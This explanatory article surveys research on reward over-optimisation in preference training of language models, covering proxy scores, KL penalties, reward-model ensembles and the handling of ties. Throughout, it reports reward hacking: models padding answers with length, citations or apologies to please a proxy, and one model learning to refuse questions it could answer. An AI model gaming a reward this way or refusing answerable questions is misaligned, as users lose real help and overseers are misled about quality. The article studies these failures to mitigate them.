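To test the theory, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √*M*. A curve based on ln *M* fit almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better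 when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the peak's slow growth. These fits are for the height of the peak, so they support the rule for the budget only indirectly.

As the number of comparisons *M* grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln *M*) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The theory also assumes that the labels are right on average. If raters consistently favour headings, more comparisons allow the model to be optimised harder towards headings.

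### A reward for looking like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, using a proxy reward based only on surface features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and length (0.3). The true reward, which was not used in training, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

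Over training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 legal test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving properly formatted answers. The share of responses with such an answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, up from 55.6% of those it answered before training, but a smaller test during training showed the opposite change in accuracy on answered questions.

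The cause was partly mechanical. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet separate this effect from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would separate the two.

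From the figures above, the average true reward on the test questions fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, although the model had become nearly useless. The change was small because a model that guesses yes or no at random scores about zero on average, and so does a model that never answers. Even a measure of true quality can miss a failure if it averages over very different kinds of behaviour.

This experiment doesn't show the rise and fall of the earlier curves because its proxy had no connection to correctness. Reward models trained on preferences do have some connection to it, but they can have similar flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. An answer key revealed the problem with the legal questions, but a model's letters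 to brothers have no answer key, so only a reader would notice if they slowly filled up with apologies.

### When over-optimisation does not appear

Over-optimisation does not always happen. When best-of-n chooses from only a handful of answers, quality usually rises with the score because the selected answers still resemble those the proxy learned from. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, they reduce the gain in quality but never reverse it. Using a larger reward model or training it on more comparisons can also move the peak in quality beyond the point where a developer would stop anyway.

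To exploit a flaw in the score, the model also has to find it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that models trained against an AI judge first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The paper also reports that the models exploited flaws only on hard prompts.

### What KL penalties and early stopping can do

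Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. With or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty just made training settle sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The penalty does not correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model restricted to a smaller region still maximises the same wrong objective inside it. Surface changes can also add little to the penalty. If a model already uses headings in half its letters, using them in every letter produces a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69, well below the 1.84 for choosing the best of 16. A penalty therefore works much better against answers that the starting model would almost never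 write than against habits it already has. The KL penalty in Sahoo and Shenk's run, with a weight of 0.02, didn't prevent the collapse.

The same 2026 paper notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty entirely. Its examples used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, where an answer can't earn points by looking good, so they are little evidence for dropping the penalty when a model is trained to write letters or stories.

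If developers keep the penalty, the choice of reference model also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested periodic resets, which replace the frozen reference model with the current one. Resets did better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model has proved accurate, while a weaker penalty only lets it move further away. A reset can only do this if the earlier rounds of training went well.

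Early stopping is simple, but the developer can't tell from the proxy score when to stop. Stiennon and colleagues located the peak by asking people to judge models trained to different degrees. For open-ended answers, there is probably no substitute for such a check, with raters who don't share the proxy's biases. A model stopped at the peak also keeps any surface habits it has already learned. In the table of letter lengths, the winners among 16 letters are already 1.77 standard deviations longer than average.

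### What ensembles can do

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The remaining one subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

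$$R = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

The set-up followed Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, though in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but they did with the plain average when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final model significantly worse.

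Three invented letters, scored by three reward models, show the limits of this approach. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Letter | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd phrasing that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mediocre advice under headings | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Better advice in plain prose | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

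The ensemble catches the odd phrasing, because only one model made that mistake. It still ranks the headings first, because all three models learned from the same raters to score them highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because in some cases every member had a similar pattern of errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

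The flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment were random, so they could affect each reward model differently. Combining models does not remove a systematic bias that they all share, such as a preference for length or confident phrasing. For example, an ensemble of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would still give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, because all five models do.

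## How can a ranking be withheld, and how does that differ from recording a tie?

A developer can withhold a ranking by leaving a pair of answers out of the preference data, so the model learns nothing from that pair. Recording a tie keeps the pair and labels its answers equally good, so training moves the model's scores for them closer together. If the answers differ only in length, the model learns from the tie to give length less weight.

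### Unreliable judgements and real disagreement

Some rankings are unreliable. An AI judge may reverse its verdict when it reads the same two letters in the other order, or a rater may pick a letter because of its headings. One letter may still be better, and a better judge or a more careful rater could identify it.

People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 15 of 25 readers prefer to send the brother a warm letter and ten a blunt one. No single ranking is right for all 25. The Bradley-Terry formula can express the split as a reward difference of ln(15/10), or 0.41, but a model that always wrote the highest-scoring letter would write a warm one for everybody. A tie would also misdescribe these readers, because none of them is indifferent.

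With only three or four raters per pair, a developer can hardly tell a careless vote from a real difference in taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, therefore collected 25 judgements of every item. They chose 50 open-ended prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. Annotators rated 15 answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers per prompt, which gave 31,250 judgements. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all 25 annotators choose the same option and highest when they spread evenly over the options. Entropy was high for many pairs, and for some the votes were spread almost evenly.

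Scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models correlated substantially less with the average human rating among answers that were similar in quality or on which annotators disagreed. Each language model's score was the probability it assigned to the answer.

Some of that drop is a statistical effect. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings across all answers. Among answers whose ratings have half the standard deviation, the same judge, making errors of the same size, would have a correlation of only about 0.35. The study therefore doesn't show that models make larger errors on contested answers. Whatever the cause, an automatic ranking of two close answers is less informative to a developer.

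For pairs, the researchers used a different measure of disagreement:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B) + 0.5\,n_{\text{tie}}}{n_A + n_B + n_{\text{tie}}}$$

Here *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of annotators who preferred each answer. If 13 prefer A and 12 prefer B, *D* is 0.48. If all 25 call the answers equal, *D* is 0.5, the highest possible value. The pairs with the most "disagreement" can therefore include some that everyone considered a tie, although ties and split votes should be treated differently.

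Close pairs are also common when both answers come from one model. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers across the 25 models were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group were about a weaver. A developer who samples several answers from one model will therefore often be asking a judge to rank near-duplicates.

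### What different filters keep

Developers have several ways of deciding which open-ended pairs to leave unranked.

| Practice | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping close pairs | Pairs with a clear winner | Near-ties and split votes |
| Repeating the ranking | Answers that the judge ranks consistently | Answers whose order changes between runs |
| Choosing by score margin | Pairs whose scores differ by a chosen amount | Pairs that are too close or too unequal |
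| Ranking by a named criterion | Pairs that differ on the criterion | Pairs that differ only in other ways |
| Imitation only | Answers that seem good enough to copy | All comparisons |

**Dropping close pairs** is an established practice. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained on pairs whose chosen answer annotators had marked as clearly better and discarded pairs of similar answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) averaged the three scores that agreed most for each pair, as the later *HelpSteer3-Preference* also did. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three scores were too far apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. This left 7,118 pairs.

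The filter removes labels that depend on which annotators happened to see the pair, but it keeps any surface preference the annotators share, because a shared preference produces a clear average.

**Repeating the ranking** applies the same idea to an AI judge. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, collected answers from seven models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set five times, shuffling the answers each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last in all five. Devine measured consistency with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0.2 for five random ones. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answer to each prompt, using either all the prompts or only the most consistently ranked ones.

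| Prompts used | Chat score (out of 10) | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9% |

A model trained on a random half of the prompts had lower chat scores in all six test languages than the model trained on the consistent half, so the benefit did not come just from using less data. However, the differences in chat score are small, and a GPT-4 model both ranked the training answers and graded the chats. The reading results are also irregular, since the 75% set gave much better results than the 50% set, which consistency alone doesn't explain.

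A judge can also be consistently wrong. Repeating a comparison removes random error but not bias, and keeping only the unanimous verdicts may make the bias stronger. Suppose two letters give the same advice, the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time, and each run is independent. The longer letter will win all five runs for 16.8% of such pairs, and the shorter one for 0.2%. If a developer keeps only these unanimous verdicts, the longer letter wins 98.6% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted weight on length rises from 0.85 to 4.24. If the judge instead always picks the longer letter in 70% of pairs and always picks the shorter one in the rest, every verdict is unanimous and the longer letter still wins 70% of pairs after filtering. Devine's filter was less strict and his answers differed in content, so this example shows a risk, not what happened in his experiment.

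**Choosing by score margin** requires a score for each answer. In *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, or by at least 4, with similar numbers of pairs in each group. Training on a difference of 2 or 3 worked best, beating a difference of 1 by an average of 1.29 points across the benchmarks and a difference of 4 or more by 5.42 points.

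Dropping the closest pairs therefore helped a little, while keeping only the most unequal pairs made results considerably worse. The researchers suggest that small differences are noisy and that large ones lead to overfitting. On Arena-Hard, the moderate group beat the close group by only 0.2 points. He and colleagues also got better results from prompts on which different models' answers had similar scores, which suggests that fine distinctions can help training if the scores are accurate. Several of their benchmarks use AI judges, so some of the gains may be stylistic.

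A margin filter depends on accurate scores. If headings add two points to a mediocre answer, the pair passes the filter because of the headings. The rule for selecting pairs can also create a surface cue. When He and colleagues took every chosen answer from the model they were training and every rejected one from other models, the model's average score over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. Reversing the sources lowered it to 15.9. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial signs of where an answer came from. For the reversed version, they also blame training that keeps making the model's own answers less likely.

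A developer who **ranks by a named criterion** records a preference only when one answer does better on that criterion. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied this to 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each of four models answered every question six times, each time from a different set of retrieved passages. Three of the six sets lacked the passage needed to answer the question. Comparing every pair of answers to the same question from the same passages gave 3,600 comparisons.

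An AI judge labelled each answer separately. When the passages contained the answer, the researchers compared two responses on four criteria in a fixed order:

1. whether the response attempted an answer
2. whether the passages supported it
3. whether it was correct
4. whether it was complete

The first criterion on which the responses differed decided the preference. When the passages did not contain the answer, the only criterion was whether the response declined to answer. If no criterion separated two responses, the researchers discarded the pair, which left 1,220 comparisons, about a third of the total. Labels from other AI judges led to the same preference in 91.7% of the retained pairs and the opposite one in 1.2%.

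Judging by a named criterion can keep length out of the verdict, but a model trained on the resulting pairs can still learn to use length. The rule here does not mention length, yet the retained pairs differed in it, because a refusal is usually shorter than an unsupported answer and a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the preferred response only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to make the lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%.

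The method suits open-ended answers only where a developer can name a criterion that matters. For the letter to the brother, one criterion might be whether it clearly refuses the loan. If both letters clearly refuse, as most from a capable model would, the developer would leave them unranked even if one was much kinder.

With **imitation only**, the developer fine-tunes the model on open-ended answers that seem good, without comparing them, and uses rankings only for verifiable answers. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer, so the model learns the example's layout and its writer's surface habits along with its advice. Someone still has to choose the examples, but only has to decide whether each one is good enough, not whether it is better than another. The results depend on the quality of the examples. In the earlier BLEU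 and ROUGE experiments, imitation helped base models considerably but made an instruct model worse when its references were poor. In the legal study, imitation was consistently less effective than DPO at teaching a model to tell good answers from bad ones.

### How a forced choice can add a surface rule

Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two answers equally good. They wanted to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Annotators could decline to choose only by declaring both answers invalid.

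The guidelines ranked instruction following first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were tied in every other respect, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. This rule is sensible for readers in a hurry and may offset a liking for long answers. But it means that annotators who judge the content equal must still label the shorter answer as better, and the training loss treats that label the same way as one based on content.

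Suppose annotators must choose the shorter answer when they find no difference, which happens in a fifth of all pairs, and length plays no part in their other choices. The shorter answer will win all of the equal pairs and half of the others, or 60% in total. If the model could use only length, its fitted weight on "longer" would be −0.41. With a tie option, the same annotators would have shown no preference for either length.

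Averaging does not remove this effect. If three annotators all apply the rule, each rates the shorter answer slightly better, so the average is clear and the pair stays in the dataset. If they disagree about which letter is more tactful, their votes may cancel out, and the filter drops the pair. The filter can therefore keep a preference that came from the instructions and discard a real difference of opinion.

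Forcing a choice can also reveal differences that a coarse rating scale misses. When two answers had the same helpfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences probably reflect real differences in quality, and others may come from the rule about length.

### What a tie teaches the model

A simple way to train on a tie is to include it with a randomly chosen winner. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

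$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where *m* is again the model's margin between the two answers. The loss is lowest when *m* is zero. Its slope is

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

This slope determines how strongly the tie pushes the two answers together. The push is zero when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, and 0.2 when it gives the longer letter a 70% chance. It never exceeds 0.5. An omitted pair has no loss, so it produces no push, whatever probability the model predicts.

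In the earlier example, the longer of two letters with equally good content wins 70% of comparisons. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 such pairs and adds 1,000 ties between letters that also differ only in length. If each tie is assigned a random winner, the longer letter wins about 500 of them. It now wins about 1,200 of 2,000 comparisons, or 60%, and the fitted weight on length falls from 0.85 to 0.41. The predicted probability settles at 60% because the original pairs, at 70%, pull it up as much as the ties, at 50%, pull it down.

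| What the developer does with the 1,000 pairs | Longer letter wins | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 70% | 0.85 |
| Drops half at random | 70% | 0.85 |
| Adds 1,000 ties | 60% | 0.41 |
| Adds 3,000 ties | 55% | 0.20 |
| Relabels them all as ties | 50% | 0 |

The change can reverse some rankings. In the earlier example, better advice was worth 0.62, but a longer letter with worse advice still came out 0.23 ahead. With a length weight of 0.41, the shorter letter with better advice leads by 0.21 and should win 55% of the time.

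Ties also help when content and length are correlated. The table below is for the earlier pairs, in which the chosen answers lead by 0.2 in content and differences in content and length have a correlation of 0.5. It uses the same straight-line approximation and adds one tie per ordinary pair, with length differences typically as large as those in the ordinary pairs.

| Chosen answers' average lead in length | Weight on length, without and with ties | Weight on content, without and with ties |
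|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.27, +0.11 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| 0 | −0.27, −0.11 | 0.53, 0.46 |

The ties reduce both a reward for length and the penalty for length that arises when a developer has equalised the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers. In both cases, the weight on content moves towards 0.40, the value it would have if length played no part.

Random labels are not the only way to use ties. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed an extension of Bradley-Terry in 1970 that treats a tie as a third possible outcome:

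$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

Here *d* is the difference in reward and ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 1, two equal answers tie a third of the time, and answers whose rewards differ by 3 tie about 18% of the time. Using this formula in DPO also pulls the scores of tied answers together, but less strongly than random labels do, because the formula allows answers of slightly different quality to tie.

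### Experiments with tie training

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, which gave the linear account of surface weights, proposed training on ties and proved that, in a simplified model, this reduces reliance on surface features. In the follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues asked which ties are most useful, since a model learns nothing from a tie between answers it already rates equally.

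They created each tie by pairing a preferred answer with a copy that differed only in surface features. For the hotel task, they replaced seven details that didn't affect which hotel was better, such as the building's age. In another task, a language model had to prefer the safer of two answers. The researchers inserted emojis into the training answers so that the safer one usually had more. They made ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy without emojis.

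The selection rule that needed the fewest resources was to train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins. The table shows how often a small Llama model then chose correctly on test pairs where the researchers had reversed the surface correlation.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
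| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selected set approached the full pool of ties, because both methods then used nearly the same data. Another rule, which needs more computation, estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on surface features. It did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

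A few ties can increase the reliance on surface features. A tie between answers that differ in several of these features affects all their weights at once, while the ordinary pairs counteract this change and the other weights readjust. In simulations with known features, Moya and colleagues correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower the reliance 99.8% of the time.

Ties were easy to produce in these tasks. Deleting an emoji leaves the advice intact, but removing the sympathetic opening from a letter to a brother may make the letter worse. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to construct reliable ties for ordinary preference data, or how many to use.

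### Letting the model decide which pairs are ties

Most existing datasets have few or no recorded ties. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to find unrecorded ties during training. Their method treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or uninformative, and uses the model's margin to decide which.

The method first subtracts the recent average margin *μ* and divides by the recent standard deviation *s*, which gives *z* = (*m* − *μ*)/*s*. It then computes three scores:

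$$\ln \pi_{\text{correct}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ln \pi_{\text{reversed}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ln \pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

The developer sets the starting weights π and the constants τ, and the method converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. With equal starting weights and both constants at 1, a pair with *z* = −2 counts as 2% correct, 96% reversed and 2% tied. The loss mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed and a tie loss in these proportions. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and the correction stays weak for pairs whose proportions are nearly equal.

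The tie loss here is ln(1 + e^{|m|}), which amounts to labelling each tie in favour of the answer the model currently scores lower. Its gradient has a magnitude of at least 0.5 for any nonzero margin m, so it pushes small margins towards zero much more strongly than randomly labelled ties do.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. With the smallest model, however, it lost to ordinary DPO on two of seven benchmarks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AlpacaEval 2, the method's win rate was 56.75%, nearly the same as a rival method's 56.5%.

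The method's weakness is that it uses the model's own preferences to correct the labels. If early training has taught the model to favour long letters, the margin will be strongly negative when a rater correctly picks a short one. The method may then treat the label as reversed and train the model towards the long letter. Subtracting the average margin can cause a similar error. If the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has *z* = −2, although its positive margin is consistent with the label. Cho and colleagues report that the sorting stayed stable in tests designed to detect such self-confirmation. Win rates against DPO don't show whether the method reduces a preference for length, since AI judges may share that preference.

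### When a tie is false

Labelling answers of different quality as ties teaches the model that the difference doesn't matter. Suppose better advice wins 90% of comparisons between letters of equal length, which gives it a weight of 2.20. If a developer adds an equal number of pairs with the same difference in advice and labels them ties, the win rate falls to 70% and the weight to 0.85. Leaving those pairs out would have kept the weight at 2.20.

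Selecting ties by margin could make this worse. A model may have a large margin on a tie because it gives too much weight to length, or because one answer is better and the tie label is wrong. The selection rule would pick both kinds of tie. The experiments in *Selective Tie Learning* used ties designed to have equal or nearly equal content, so they don't show how the rule performs on tie labels from raters who overlook real differences.

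Developers also create false ties when they record a tie because an AI judge's verdict changed with the order in which it saw the answers. The change shows that the judge is unreliable on that pair, not that the answers are equally good. For training, it is safer to leave the pair out unless separate evidence shows that the answers are equal.

A split among human raters is harder to classify. If 13 readers prefer the warm letter and 12 the blunt one, a tie roughly describes the group, even though every reader had a preference. Recording a tie may still be useful to a developer who wants the model to keep writing both kinds of letter, since it makes training less likely to favour either one. But it also makes the model less likely to learn which readers want which letter.

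### Ties in evaluation

Dropping ties from an evaluation makes its result look more decisive. Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 100 prompts, and the new model wins 12, loses 8 and ties 80. Without the ties, its win rate is 60%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52%, which better reflects how little has changed. A model that won 45, lost 30 and tied 25 would also score 60% without ties, although the judge found a difference on 75 prompts instead of 20.

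The same applies to benchmarks built from filtered pairs. The legal study's 81.8% accuracy covers only pairs that one of the named criteria had already separated. It doesn't measure how well the model would rank the other two-thirds of the comparisons, where the better answer, if there was one, differed in some other way.

Agreement between raters also rises when researchers remove the pairs or votes that raters disagreed on. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 for their raw preferences. Keeping the three most similar votes per pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and also dropping pairs whose average was near zero raised it to 0.878. The 0.878 describes how consistent the filtered training data are, so 0.489 is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how often people agree about a new pair of answers.

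## Does leaving open-ended answers unranked keep surface preferences out, and at what cost?

Leaving open-ended answers unranked keeps a model from learning any surface preferences those rankings would contain. But the model can still learn surface preferences from the remaining rankings and apply them to open-ended answers. Leaving these answers unranked also gives up much of the improvement that ranking them would bring, at least as AI judges measure it.

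### The case for withholding

Suppose an AI judge ranks answer B higher only because its letter advice has headings. If the developer leaves that pair out, the judge's mistake cannot change the model.

Leaving a pair of letters unranked keeps out the judge's biases even when the developer doesn't know what they are. Marking a long and a short letter as tied reduces a preference for length, but someone has to suspect that preference first. Leaving the pair unranked also removes a preference for confident phrasing, apologies, or some habit that nobody has noticed yet. And if no proxy scores the letters, training cannot over-optimise them against one.

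The arithmetic answers can stay in training because a verifier's labels contain no direct reward for style.

All of this applies only to the omitted pairs. It does not establish how the letters change while the model trains on everything else, or whether they improve.

### An experiment that varied prompts and rewards separately

Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model many times with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, changing only the prompts and the reward. Each run used 5,000 prompts and had no KL penalty. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, with reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

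On the mathematics and web prompts, the reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the whole answer without seeing the reference. On the chat prompts, it could come only from the reward model.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and win rates on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The paper gives one range of lengths for both verifier runs.

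| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Median AlpacaEval answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 | 668 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 | 434–440 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 | 400 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 | 434–440 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 | 528 |
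| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 | 665 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 | 729 |

The run with a verifier on mathematics shows what a developer would get by ranking no open-ended answers. Its AlpacaEval answers were about a third shorter than the base model's, but the win rate rose from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the win rate to 61.2 and produced the longest answers of any run in the table.

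Training on more verifiable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The gap was similar for the larger Qwen3-8B base model, which scored 35.6 after mathematics training and 63.6 after chat training.

Much of the gain from training with a verifier probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's answers hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. The mean length fell from 1,444 tokens to 861, but the median rose from 613 to 734. Because the typical answer on this benchmark got longer, the shorter AlpacaEval answers don't show that training with a verifier shortens answers in general.

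### How far can the judged gains be trusted?

An AI judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, produced all the win rates in the table, so they are a proxy for the quality of open-ended answers. The reward model learned from preference data and may well share some of the judge's preferences. A model trained on the reward model's scores could then win more comparisons without giving better advice.

Length accounts for some of the advantage. Correcting for it lowered the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval win rate by 7.6 points, from 68.8% to 61.2%, but lowered the mathematics-trained model's by only 0.9 points. The model trained on half mathematics and half chat dropped by 14.1 points.

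On Arena-Hard, Yin and colleagues also adjusted for length and Markdown together. The chat-trained model's win rate fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap between them shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2. This adjustment can't remove credit for a confident tone or a sympathetic opening, because it doesn't measure them.

The researchers then had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade three of the models again.

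| Model trained on | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

The chat-trained model still came first by much more than the margin of error of about 2 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that its advantage does not come from the choice of judge. Agreement between the two AI judges makes it unlikely that one judge's peculiarities produced the result, but the judges could share a preference, as most of those in Soumik's study did for Markdown, and no human readers rated the answers. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since the Arena-Hard gap was half as large with Gemini as the judge as with Qwen.

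### What a model carries to new questions

Leaving the letters unranked protects them only if the model doesn't apply surface habits it learned elsewhere. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which of a grader's preferences the model carries over to questions that were not in training. They did 814 GRPO training runs on two instruct models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each run, the model learned to answer 750 short factual questions without looking anything up, or to reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an "I don't know" 0.5. The grader was an answer key, an AI judge, or a program in which the researchers had planted errors.

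Verdicts on single answers had little effect on other questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct knowledge also hardly carried over to new questions. Training with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader with no knowledge of the answers.

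The model did learn to refuse a whole kind of question when a judge rejected most of its correct answers to that kind. The training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the Llama model answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of the questions about 187 other former-state capitals it had known, although it still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

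To show that the verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 capitals. The model refused 5% of questions about unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

Models also carried the rewarded form of an answer over to new questions. In eight runs, the grader rewarded correct answers as usual but also accepted 80% of wrong answers that had at least five words. In all eight, the model then gave longer answers to new questions, and this effect was 0.67 times as large as on the training questions. For the individual wrong answers that one judge rewarded, the same ratio was 0.09.

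A change of form can be useful. When one judge's training led the Llama model to reply in full sentences, about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong on one dataset came out right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. (Yue and Vance note that the check on these answers was sometimes generous.)

Verifiers can cause such damage too, so ranking only verifiable answers doesn't guarantee clean labels. One dataset's string-matching answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a closer check counted as right. Because these errors affected all kinds of questions, the models learned to refuse in general, and in four of six runs the Qwen model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

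### What this implies for letters

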